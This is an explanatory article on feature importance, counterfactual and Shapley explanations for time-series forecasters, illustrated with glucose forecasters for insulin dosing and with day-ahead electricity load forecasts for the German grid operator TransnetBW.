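# Explaining time-series forecasts: feature importance, counterfactuals and causal-impact analysis in high-stakes use

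## What it means to explain a forecast

A time-series forecast estimates future values of a quantity from past data. For example, it might estimate tomorrow's electricity demand from the demand of recent weeks, or a patient's glucose level in half an hour from the morning's readings. The model that makes the estimate is called a forecaster. Some forecasters are short formulas that anyone can read, but others are neural networks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and even their builders cannot tell from these numbers why one forecast was high and the next low.

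Researchers have developed two main ways to explain a forecast. Feature importance scores each input by how much it contributed to the forecast, or to the forecast's accuracy. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually as close as possible to the real one, that would have led to a different, desired forecast. A related technique, causal-impact analysis, estimates an event's effect by comparing what happened with a forecast of what would have happened without the event.

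People want explanations for different reasons. Some want to check the model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced the SHAP family of methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hoped that interpretation would show how to improve a model and produce "appropriate user trust". Others want to decide what to do. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) addressed this need by proposing explanations that show a refused loan applicant what to change before applying again. Still others have to justify to a patient or a regulator why they relied on a forecast. An explanation that serves one purpose may not serve another. For example, a score that helps an engineer find a fault may not tell a control-room operator what to do.

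### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the literature shares the set-up that Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) use in *PAX-TS*. The forecaster takes a window x, which holds the last b time steps of d series, and returns a forecast ŷ for the next h steps. An input value's lag is how far back it lies, and the horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Many forecasters also take covariates, which are series they use but do not predict. *Causal‐Guided Ultra‐Long‐Term Time Series Forecasting Via Anticipated Covariates* gives rainfall for hydropower and upcoming holidays for consumer demand as examples. The future values of some covariates, such as holidays, are known in advance.

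A forecaster is multivariate if it takes in several series, predicts several, or both. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) trained some forecasters that take in several series on weather records from Jena. They used the past 24 hours of 14 hourly series to predict temperature for the next 24 hours. Each forecast therefore drew on 336 input cells, where a cell is one series at one lag.

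This structure makes a forecast harder to explain than a single classification, such as a loan decision. A classifier returns one label, so "why this label?" is a complete question. A forecaster returns a whole path, and Kreuzer and colleagues observe that users ask about parts of it, such as why the value for 15:00 is so low or how to raise the trend. Methods built for classifiers are not well suited to such questions.

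An input can also matter only at one lag or for one part of the horizon. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) point out in *NVExplain* that the lags that shape the next few steps differ from those that shape later ones. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, found an example in monthly Google searches for sake in Japan. Raising the forecast through searches for Japanese cuisine required a steady increase from the start of the period, whereas raising it through searches for hot pot required an increase mainly near the end. A single score per series would hide that difference, but a separate score for every cell and future step would be too much to read. One Jena forecast has 336 cells and 24 future steps, which makes 8,064 scores.

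The third difficulty is that neighbouring values are correlated. Most importance methods withhold an input and measure how the forecast changes. Tunyi (2026) objects in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* that the value two steps back is not independent of the value one step back, so replacing one and keeping the other creates histories that the real system would not produce. For example, if the temperature was 0 degrees at seven, eight and nine o'clock, changing only the eight o'clock reading to 10 gives the forecaster a sequence that never occurs in real weather. The forecaster will still return a number, but its training gives no reason to rely on that number.

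### Explanations of what, exactly

An analyst computes a post-hoc explanation after training, without altering the model; *CoLaX* (2026) contrasts this with transparency by design. N-BEATS, one of the forecasters that Kreuzer and colleagues review, has a built-in explanation because it produces a trend and a seasonal component that add up to the forecast. *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* takes up Cynthia Rudin's argument for preferring inherently interpretable models and taking great care with post-hoc methods where decisions are critical. Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on the forecaster an organisation already runs, however complicated it is. However, the explanation is then separate from the model and may not agree with it.

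Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations behind the output. It also explains that faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe a large model's decision process directly and therefore rely on proxies.

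Li and colleagues used a typical proxy for faithfulness. They replaced the lags that an explanation ranked highest with average values. A future step passed if its forecast moved by at least a set minimum and by clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked lags. On a weather dataset, their own method passed at 96% of steps, the Shapley-based TimeSHAP at 65% and random scores at 7%. On an epidemiological dataset, integrated gradients passed at 76% and their method at 67%. Which method counts as most faithful therefore depends on the data. The test is also flawed because replacing a window's most important lags with averages creates an unnatural input.

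Explanations can also be local, covering one forecast, or global, covering the forecaster's overall behaviour. Tunyi gives a global example from a neural network trained on Beijing air-pollution data with a window of 24 time steps. When Tunyi kept the four most recent steps and replaced the other twenty with a fixed baseline, the network's forecasts changed on average by less than a small tolerance. This result is useful to anyone who assumed the network drew on the whole window, and no explanation of a single forecast could establish it. However, global methods that work on any forecaster are scarce. *INSIGHTS* (2026) found no reliable one for time-series prediction and proposed its own.

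The explanations discussed so far are about the model, not the world it forecasts. Inputs always cause the model's prediction, because the model computes it from them, but they rarely cause the outcome itself, a distinction made in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful to the model even when the model is wrong. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning* demonstrates this with a model trained on a small dataset with added noise variables. The model relied on some of the noise, and the SHAP scores reflected that.

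Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew the same contrast by calculating Shapley values in two ways for one model. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The first method gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it, while the second gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. The methods differ only in what they substitute for a withheld input. Chen and colleagues defend the first for a loan applicant who needs to know how the bank's model works, and the second for a biologist looking for genes worth testing.

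### The Shapley value

In game theory the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the forecast is the winnings. Start with every input withheld, bring the inputs back one at a time, and record how far the forecast moves when input i arrives. The movement may depend on which inputs came earlier, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. That average is the Shapley value of input i. In symbols, for n inputs:

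φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of inputs that does not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the forecast with only the inputs in S restored. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A forecaster small enough to check by hand shows the formula at work. Suppose that

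tomorrow's load (GW) = 2 + 0.5 × yesterday's load (GW) − 0.2 × temperature (°C)

and that a withheld input takes its value from a reference day with a load of 10 GW and a temperature of 10 degrees. The forecast for the reference day is 5 GW. Today's input is 12 GW and 0 degrees, and the forecast is 8 GW. Restoring the load first moves the forecast from 5 to 6, and the temperature then moves it to 8. In the opposite order it goes from 5 to 7 to 8. Either way the load contributes +1 GW and the cold +2 GW. For a linear model each contribution is simply the coefficient times the input's departure from the reference, a formula that both Lundberg and Lee and Chen and colleagues give with the average input as the reference.

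The two contributions add up to 3 GW, the difference between 5 and 8. This additivity holds for every forecaster, linear or not, and is a large part of the method's appeal because the scores account for the whole forecast. The averaging matters only when inputs interact. Suppose the forecaster had an extra term that added 1 GW only when load was high and temperature low. Each order would assign that extra gigawatt to whichever input came second, so averaging the two orders would split it equally, giving 1.5 GW for load and 2.5 GW for temperature.

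Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values combine additivity with two other reasonable conditions: a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect. This result holds only once v is fixed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses how much the scores depend on that choice. In the load example, switching to a colder reference day (10 GW and 0 degrees) would leave the load's score at +1 but cut the temperature's from +2 to zero, even though the forecaster and today's input would stay the same.

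An analyst can also score accuracy instead of the forecast itself. Zhao and colleagues set v to minus the squared error, so an input gets a positive score if restoring it brings the forecast closer to what later happened. If tomorrow's load turned out to be 6 GW, the scores in the example would be −1 for load and −2 for temperature. Both inputs raised the forecast and, on average, made it less accurate. Either version is impractical to compute in full when there are many groups. The 336 cells of a Jena window form 2³³⁶ groups, so Zhao and colleagues sampled orders at random.

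### The counterfactual objective

A counterfactual explanation starts from the forecast that somebody would have preferred. Let f be the forecaster, x the real input and y′ the desired forecast. The search is for a changed input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(f(x′) − y′)² + λ d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the prediction is from the target. The function d measures how far x′ has moved from the real input, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Wachter and colleagues, who gave the objective its standard form, put the weight on the target term instead and raised it until the prediction came close enough. For a forecast over several steps, Kinjo adds up the squared distances to a target path, weighting each step so that a user can prioritize the whole path or only its end.

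Suppose the operator wanted a forecast of 7 GW instead of 8, and let d be the sum of the squared changes in load (in gigawatts) and temperature (in degrees). When λ is 0.29, the best compromise gives a forecast of 7.5 GW, halfway to the target. As λ approaches zero, the forecast approaches 7 GW and the solution approaches the smallest change that reaches the target exactly, which lowers yesterday's load by about 1.72 GW and raises the temperature by about 0.69 degrees. Most of the change is in the load, which the Shapley values ranked second.

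The two results are consistent. Temperature has the larger Shapley value because it is 10 degrees from the reference, at 0.2 GW per degree, while load is only 2 GW away, at 0.5 GW per GW of load. The counterfactual search doesn't use the reference day. It starts from today's input and moves in the direction that lowers the forecast fastest, which favors load because a one-unit change in load lowers the forecast more than a one-unit change in temperature.

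Such disagreement is common in practice. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers of income and credit risk. On two of three datasets, they could generate more counterfactuals by changing inputs outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. They regard the methods as complementary. An importance score tends to show whether an input's value is enough to produce the output, while a counterfactual tends to show whether that value was necessary. A reader who sees only one can easily assume that it answers both questions.

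But the size of "one unit" depends on an arbitrary choice of measurement scale. The table shows the smallest change that brings the forecast to exactly 7 GW under each of four ways of measuring distance.

| Distance measured in | Change in yesterday's load | Change in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GW and °C | −1.72 GW | +0.69 °C |
| GW and °F | −1.91 GW | +0.24 °C |
| MW and °C | almost none | +5.00 °C |
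| Typical spreads (here 1 GW and 5 °C) | −0.40 GW | +4.00 °C |

Rewriting the load in megawatts turns a change of 1.72 into one of 1,720, so the search avoids changing the load. The Shapley values stay at +1 and +2 in either unit. Wachter and colleagues found the same problem in a model of law students' first-year grades. With an unscaled distance, one student with a previous grade average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4 to reach the average prediction. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in them counted as small. After scaling, the proposed grade average was 2.9, and most of the change was in the exam score.

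Their preferred distance adds up the absolute changes, each divided by that input's typical deviation from its median. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) confirms that rescaling an input then doesn't change the solution. However, the solution still depends, somewhat arbitrarily, on how much each input varies in the data. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two lenders. One lender's records equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and the other's with $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different advice. The same problem affects the load forecaster. If load typically deviates by 1 GW and temperature by 5 degrees, the counterfactual is 5 degrees warmer with no change in load. In a mild climate where temperature typically deviates by only 1 degree, it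 is 2 GW less load with no change in temperature.

No choice of distance would give the operator an action to take, because yesterday's load has already happened and nobody can set the temperature. The search also varies the two inputs independently, although cold weather raises load. Barocas and colleagues note that, in general, a change in an input need not correspond to any action a person could take, and that real actions tend to change several inputs at once. Entering 10.28 GW and 0.69 degrees into the forecaster would lower its forecast to 7 GW but would not change tomorrow's consumption. Kinjo, who names temperature as a variable beyond control, restricts the search to inputs that somebody can set, but this forecaster has none.

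## Two glucose forecasters with equal accuracy and different views of insulin

A person with type 1 diabetes can set one of the forecaster's inputs, insulin, whereas the operator in the load example could set neither input. The person's body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they take it as a drug, partly as a steady background supply (basal insulin) and partly in single doses (boluses), mostly at meals. They aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). Long periods above that range damage nerves, kidneys and eyes. Too much insulin pushes glucose below the range, which can cause confusion, seizures and, rarely, death, as Khadem, Nemat and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*.

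A glucose forecaster can warn of a coming high or low, or it can help choose an insulin dose. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes the second use, in which a control algorithm uses the forecaster to predict how each candidate dose would affect glucose. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) built two forecasters for this purpose in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*. The two forecasters were almost equally accurate, but only one could recommend a dose.

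### Two networks, one patient

Both forecasters were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a series one step at a time and carry a memory forward. At each step, learned "gates" control what enters and leaves the memory. Each network had a single layer of 64 units and three inputs: glucose from a sensor under the skin, insulin delivered, and carbohydrates eaten. Prendin and colleagues trained separate versions to forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

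All the data came from one woman aged 40 to 60, one of 12 people in the OhioT1DM dataset. The researchers trained the forecasters on the first six weeks of her records and tested them on the last ten days. They chose her because she had logged her meals and insulin more completely than the others. Another participant had recorded 31 of at least 141 meals.

The networks differed in one layer. The plain network received each dose as a spike, such as five units at the moment of injection and then nothing. The filtered network had a preprocessing layer that turned the spikes into two running estimates. Insulin on board is the amount of injected insulin that is still active, and carbohydrates on board is the amount of carbohydrate eaten that has yet to reach the bloodstream. If half of a four-unit bolus is still active after two hours, it adds two units to insulin on board. The layer used fixed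 curves based on typical patients, with insulin fading over six hours, and training could not change them. Because insulin and carbohydrates followed different curves, the two inputs no longer rose and fell together.

At 30 minutes, the root mean square error, which penalizes large misses heavily, was 21.43 mg/dl for the plain network and 21.67 for the filtered one. At 60 minutes, the errors were 33.16 and 33.45. Both networks anticipated changes in glucose equally early. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have slightly preferred the plain network.

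### Why the records hide what insulin does

Insulin and carbohydrates are hard to separate because people calculate one from the other. Ur Rehman, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events*, give the standard formula for a mealtime bolus:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (current glucose − target glucose) / CF

CR is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how much one unit lowers glucose. The first term increases the dose for larger meals.

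Suppose that a patient always takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate at meals, and that over the next hour each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dl while each unit lowers it by 10 mg/dl. A 10-gram meal with its unit of insulin then raises glucose by 30 mg/dl. A forecaster with the correct effects would predict this rise, but so would one that assigned +3 to each gram and no effect to insulin, or one that assigned +2 to each gram and +10 to each unit, wrongly treating insulin as raising glucose. All three are equally accurate at every meal. Their predictions differ only when the patient takes insulin without eating, and if such moments are rare, they barely affect the average error.

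Real insulin doses are not exactly proportional to meals, so real records hold some information about the separate effects of insulin and meals, but a network can reach a low error without using it. Prendin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models associated insulin with rising glucose, including a 2020 paper on checking neural networks against known glucose–insulin behaviour.

### Reading the SHAP summary plots

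To see what each network had learned, Prendin and colleagues drew SHAP summary plots, which have one row per input, with the most important at the top. Each dot in a row is one moment in the training data. Its horizontal position is the input's SHAP value, so a dot lies to the right of zero if the input raised the forecast and to the left if it lowered it. The dot's colour shows the input's own value, with magenta for high and cyan for low. A physiologically sound forecaster should have its magenta dots on the left for insulin and on the right for carbohydrates.

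In the plain network, high insulin was associated with higher forecasts at both horizons. Carbohydrates raised some 30-minute forecasts and lowered others, but consistently raised the 60-minute forecasts. In the filtered network, carbohydrates raised forecasts and insulin lowered them at both horizons, as expected. For one dinner with about 90 grams of carbohydrate and more than five units of insulin, its 30-minute forecast had SHAP values of +0.76 for carbohydrates and −0.27 for insulin.

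The plots don't mark faults. A reader has to know that insulin lowers glucose, and even then an unexpected sign can have more than one cause. For example, Prendin and colleagues note that exercise lowers glucose and could make carbohydrates appear to do so. They also describe a version of SHAP in which an input's score also reflects its correlation with other inputs, as with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. Under that version, insulin could score positively merely because people take it with food. But Prendin and colleagues' worked example uses the formula for independent inputs, under which a positive score does reflect the network's own response.

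### Replaying five meals

The researchers then connected each network to a simple dosing rule. It ran two hours after a meal and considered a corrective bolus only if glucose was above 180 mg/dl. For each dose i on a fixed list, it fed the dose to the network, took the resulting forecast ĝ(i), and computed

cost = (ĝ(i) − 120)² + 10 i²

The recommended dose was the one that minimised the cost function. The first term favours a forecast near 120 mg/dl, and the second penalises large doses.

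Prendin and colleagues used a simulator called ReplayBG to estimate what would have happened if the patient had taken these doses. It fits a physiological model of glucose and insulin to a stretch of the patient's records, then reruns that stretch with different treatment. They replayed the five eight-hour periods that began with a meal and in which the patient afterwards ate nothing more and took no corrective bolus.

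The plain network recommended no insulin in any of these cases, so its results equalled those without advice, with a median of 60.9% of the time in the target range. With the filtered network, the median rose to 80.7% at the 30-minute horizon and 79.2% at the 60-minute horizon. The gain at the 30-minute horizon is roughly an extra hour and a half in range over eight hours. Median time below 70 mg/dl stayed at zero throughout.

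This is good evidence that the plain network was useless for dosing. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Prendin and colleagues that an uninterpreted model could be dangerous, because the faulty network failed by recommending no insulin. Suppose the forecast without insulin is 200 mg/dl. If each unit lowers the forecast by 20, four units bring it to 120 and the dosing rule's cost function drops from 6,400 to 160. If each unit raises it by 20, every dose increases both terms of the cost function, so the rule selects zero. A network with the wrong sign for insulin's effect will therefore never recommend insulin while its forecast is above 120.

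The same network could do harm under a rule that ran at all hours. If the forecast were 80 mg/dl, the network's reversed sign would make two units of insulin look like the best dose, because they would appear to raise glucose to 120. They would actually push a low value lower. The requirement that glucose already exceed 180 made this case unlikely in the replay.

A network can also recommend an unsafe dose if it gets the sign of insulin's effect right but underestimates its size. Suppose the network lowers the earlier 200 mg/dl forecast by only 2 mg/dl per unit of insulin instead of 20. The rule then recommends 11 units instead of four, a severe overdose. The filtered network's advice varied with the forecast horizon. For the same patient and meals, the median total was 4.3 units with 30-minute forecasts and 2.4 with 60-minute forecasts, possibly because insulin has less time to act within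 30 minutes, so the rule recommends more.

The comparison was also a weak test of the network. The replayed periods excluded any in which the patient had corrected high glucose herself, and the simulator is built so that insulin lowers glucose, so almost any moderate dose would have done better than no dose. A harder test would have compared the network with the second term of the standard bolus formula, which calculates a correction without a forecaster. The five periods all came from one unusually diligent patient, so they give little evidence of how large the improvement would be for other people.

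### Finding the fault without SHAP

Varying the insulin input would very probably have exposed the problem. The dosing rule already feeds the network one dose after another and collects the forecasts. A graph of those forecasts against the dose would have shown whether they rose or fell as the dose increased, and how steeply. The steepness matters for dosing, as the example of the 11 units shows, and a summary plot does not give it directly. The recommendations alone are less informative than the graph, because a network that hardly responded to insulin would also recommend none.

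Tunyi's objection to changing one input while holding its neighbours fixed is weaker here. Insulin without food may be uncommon in the records, but a corrective bolus is exactly that, so a forecaster that cannot handle it is unfit for the task. SHAP is more useful when nobody knows which input to suspect, because it covers every input over the whole record. It also revealed the plain network's trouble with carbohydrates. This advantage is small here because there are only three inputs, and two have known effects.

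In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) applied the direct test to forecasters for 25 people. Whenever glucose was at least 180 mg/dl, they added a bolus of up to two units to the input and checked whether the forecast fell or stayed the same. The table shows each model's error and its results for the largest bolus. The errors come from recordings with basal insulin data, while the response figures are medians across all three horizons and include recordings without basal data.

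| Forecaster | Mean absolute error at 30 minutes (mg/dl) | Forecasts that fell or stayed the same after a bolus |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 15.81 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 41% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 16.23 | 71% |
| The same network, trained with a physiological model | 16.24 | 85% |
| LSTM | 17.52 | 1% |
| Physiological model alone | 18.89 | 100% |

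The most accurate forecaster responded correctly in about one case in nine. Two networks with nearly the same error (16.23 and 16.24) differed by 14 percentage points in how often they responded correctly. When glucose was low, all the models responded correctly to extra carbohydrates in nearly every record, perhaps because people treat low glucose by eating without taking insulin, so those records separate the effect of carbohydrates from that of insulin.

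These results also cast doubt on whether preprocessing reliably fixes the problem. The LSTM that failed in 99% of cases had insulin on board and carbohydrates on board among its inputs. Unlike Prendin and colleagues' filtered network, it also received the raw doses, which may explain the difference. The model that reached 85% was more strongly constrained, because training penalized it for disagreeing with a physiological equation in which insulin can only lower glucose. Even so, two extra units of insulin lowered its median 60-minute forecast by only 3.9 mg/dl.

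### When a pump sets the dose

Automated pumps add another source of confusion because they deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured the effect with a simulator of adult patients whose pumps followed a commercial control algorithm. In the ordinary simulated records, basal insulin correlated positively with later glucose (0.45). When the researchers varied the basal insulin and kept the patient, history and meals the same, the correlation was −0.93.

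The researchers trained seven forecasters on the ordinary records and tested them on the altered insulin plans. When predicting glucose four hours after a change in basal insulin, six of the seven got the direction wrong in more than 90% of cases. The seventh could not respond to insulin at all. One of the six was a linear formula, a weighted sum of past glucose and insulin values, so the fault is not limited to neural networks. Replacing a black box with a model that people can read would not have removed the fault, although it might have made it easier to find.

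The linear formula did much better with boluses, predicting the right direction in 86% of cases. Yet when choosing among 14 bolus options, it picked the one with the lowest simulated risk in only 6% of episodes, compared with 31% for the best forecaster. The scoring may have favoured large doses because it ignored lows after four hours, but capping the doses did not solve the problem. A correct sign in a SHAP plot is therefore necessary for a dosing model, but it does not show whether the model can choose a good dose.

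One remedy is to train on data in which insulin varies independently of food. *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) did this by simulating the same meals with and without boluses. Another is to penalize the model during training for responding wrongly to planned insulin and carbohydrates, as *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) does. The penalty adds knowledge that is missing from the records, but the paper warns that it does not guarantee a correct causal effect. It also notes that a model can rank doses correctly and still respond too weakly to them.

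### What explanations add, and what accuracy leaves out

Readers can easily excuse a suspicious sign in an explanation of a glucose model. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) applied LIME to a model trained on the OhioT1DM data. LIME approximates a model around one input with a simple formula. In one forecast of 148.7 mg/dl, the bolus contributed +2.9, which they suggested reflected a mismatch or delay in the effect of insulin. A delay can explain why insulin has not yet lowered glucose, but the link between boluses and meals better explains why the contribution was positive. Varying the dose in the model would have helped to determine which explanation was right.

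A single importance score for each input can also make insulin look unimportant. Ur Rehman and colleagues used records from 179 adults to train classifiers that predict glucose highs and lows in the four hours after a meal. Ordinary SHAP scores showed little influence from either carbohydrates or the insulin bolus. The researchers then calculated SHAP interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two inputs beyond their separate contributions. These showed a clear joint effect, with large meals and large boluses together raising the predicted risk of both highs and lows. *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction*, a systematic review, cautions that such explanations are not causal and can be unstable when inputs are correlated. It recommends that researchers report how stable their explanations are and which reference data they used.

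Accuracy has a similar limitation, because an average over all moments is a poor measure of performance at the few that matter for a decision. *MetaboNet-Bench* therefore reports performance after meals and insulin corrections alongside the usual error measures. Namazi and Shakeri found that, at a target of two false alarms per patient per day, forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' warning of only 50% of the lows that began soon after a bolus, compared with 68% of other lows.

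In their largest group of patients, the better model depended on the use. A GRU had a lower 60-minute error than a linear model called DLinear, 24.1 against 26.4 mg/dl. But at the same rate of false alarms, DLinear warned of 86% of lows in time and the GRU 79%. Although DLinear gave the best warnings in that group, it would be useless for choosing a dose because it cannot respond to insulin.

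## Electricity demand forecasts for a German grid operator

The glucose networks had three inputs, so a researcher could check them by varying one at a time, but a model that forecasts demand on a power grid can use tens of thousands of input values. Grid operators forecast the next day's load, the power that consumers draw from the grid, to balance supply and demand and to find lines that may overload. TransnetBW runs the high-voltage grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where demand typically peaks at about 14 gigawatts. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to explain a year of day-ahead load forecasts for TransnetBW. They concluded that the models can serve as "transparent and reliable tools", but their evidence is much stronger for accuracy than for transparency.

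### Forecasters that arrive already trained

Both forecasters in the study are time-series foundation models. Developers train such a model on a large collection of series, and it can then forecast a new series without further training. The user supplies only the recent history, and the model infers the daily and weekly patterns from it.

Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters. Its network alternates between combining information from different times within a series and combining information from different series at the same time (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2025). Neither operation needs a fixed number of series, so a user can add or drop covariates. Few suitable datasets contain informative covariates, so the developers generated artificial data by linking separate series, sometimes with a delay.

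The model can infer how a covariate affects the target from the history alone. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested this in an expanded *Chronos-2* on river flow in 1,582 German catchments, although the training data had contained no river-flow records. The median score was 0.15 with past flow alone and 0.68 with weather covariates, where 1 is perfect.

The other forecaster, TabPFN-TS, adapts a model built for tables. Each hour becomes a row with columns for the time of day, weekday, month and covariates, and the model predicts the load for tomorrow's rows.

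### Standing in for a missing input

The Shapley formula needs a forecast for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. At its full input length, Chronos-2 takes 8,192 hours of load. Three covariates, each covering the same hours plus the next 24, bring the input to 32,840 values. Zhao and colleagues had to sample with only 336.

To withhold an input, such as the temperature in a forecast for a January night, the analyst must decide what the model receives in its place. The usual approach is background sampling, which draws temperatures from other days in the training data and averages the resulting forecasts. It draws them without regard to the other inputs, so some will come from July. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 30 °C in winter and a Monday midnight followed by Friday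 noon. Tunyi's objection to unnatural histories applies to such inputs. Background sampling is also slow. In the paper's example, explaining one week-long load forecast takes 4,368,000 model runs, even with only ten random orders of the inputs.

Using a fixed value, such as the average temperature, takes only one run per subset, but the scores then depend on that value, as they did on the reference day in the first load example. If the stand-in for a holiday flag is "not a holiday", the flag scores zero on every ordinary day, even if the forecaster relies on it heavily. Some inputs, such as the day of the week, also have no sensible average.

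Conditional sampling draws only temperatures that fit the remaining inputs, such as those from other cold nights with a similar load. This keeps the inputs realistic but can assign importance to an input that the model ignores, as with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues measured the effect in *Correlations Matter in Explanations for Energy Systems* (2026). They trained a linear model on two useful inputs and a useless third that was correlated with the second. The model gave the third input almost no weight, but as the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, that input's share of importance rose from about 3% to 28%, while the second input's share fell from about 66% to 39%. Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate, and the standard SHAP software has no practical conditional method for non-linear models.

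The remaining option is to leave the temperature out. Most forecasting models cannot run without an input they were trained with, but foundation models accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates. Chronos-2 also accepts missing values, which it replaces with zeros and marks to distinguish them from real zeros.

Leaving an input out avoids creating impossible weather, but it distorts the score in another way. Without the temperature, the model can still infer some of the cold from the high load of recent days. The score therefore measures what temperature adds to various sets of other inputs, which may differ from how the complete model responds to temperature. Nikoltchovska and colleagues found a related problem when they retrained a model on every subset of inputs. A useless input gained credit because it could partly replace another input whenever that one was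 absent. Chronos-2 also rescales each series by the average and spread of its available values, so removing last winter's load changes the numbers that represent this week's load.

### 128 forecasts for each explanation

Hertel and colleagues grouped the inputs to reduce the number of subsets, an idea they took from two earlier methods. TimeSHAP groups consecutive time steps and replaces missing values with a baseline, while WindowSHAP scores whole windows instead of single steps. In the TransnetBW study, they divided past load into four blocks: the last day, the six days before it, the three weeks before those, and everything older. Temperature, irradiance (the strength of sunlight) and a holiday flag (1 on Sundays and public holidays, 0 on other days) were each a separate group.

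Seven groups have 2⁷ = 128 subsets. For each subset, the algorithm builds an input without the other groups. If the subset lacks the oldest load, the history starts later. If it lacks a more recent block, Chronos-2 receives a series with a gap, while TabPFN-TS, which cannot handle missing load values, receives a table without those rows. If it lacks a covariate, the algorithm removes that covariate entirely. The model then forecasts the next 24 hours from each input, except for the empty subset, where the algorithm uses the average load of roughly the past year, a flat line. The Shapley formula turns the 128 forecasts into one contribution per group for each hour, measured from that line.

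Chronos-2 took 0.066 seconds to make a forecast and 5.1 seconds to explain it. TabPFN-TS took 5.5 seconds to make a forecast and 367 seconds to explain it. Both explanations took less than 128 times as long as a forecast because most of the inputs were smaller. At these speeds, explaining one forecast a day for a year takes about half an hour with Chronos-2 and 37 hours with TabPFN-TS.

Hertel and colleagues call the resulting values exact because the algorithm evaluates every subset instead of a sample, but the values are exact only for this grouping. Suppose any one of five inputs, the four load blocks and a calendar covariate, is enough to raise a forecast by 1,000 megawatts (MW). The input added first gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, each input gets 200 MW and past load gets 800 MW in total. If the analyst treats past load as one group, it and the covariate get 500 MW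 each. The covariate's share rises from 20% to 50%, although the model and the forecast are the same.

### Low importance, large gain in accuracy

Hertel and colleagues tested the forecasters on data from October 2024 to September 2025, making a new 24-hour forecast every hour. They compared the forecasters with a baseline that repeats the last day of the same type and with a Transformer they trained on TransnetBW's own records. Chronos-2 is also based on the Transformer, a kind of neural network.

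| Forecaster | TransnetBW records used in training | Mean absolute error (MW) | Root mean square error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the same type | none | 325.9 | 451.2 |
| TabPFN-TS, past load only | none | 238.1 | 398.8 |
| Chronos-2, past load only | none | 214.0 | 356.9 |
| Transformer | 1 year | 213.4 | 318.9 |
| TabPFN-TS with covariates | none | 163.2 | 250.5 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | none | 156.2 | 229.1 |
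| Transformer | 8.75 years | 150.2 | 206.8 |

With covariates, Chronos-2 performed within 4% of a network trained on almost nine years of local data. The covariates reduced Chronos-2's mean absolute error by 27%, but they account for only about 11% of feature importance, measured as their share of the absolute Shapley values over the year.

| Input group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load, last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
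| Load, rest of the last week | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load, previous three weeks | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load, older | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holiday flag | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Importance measures how far an input moves the forecast away from the flat line, not how accurate the forecast is. Most of that movement is the ordinary rise in load each morning and its fall at night and at weekends, all of which the model can predict from past load. The error depends on the variation that remains after the model has reproduced this routine.

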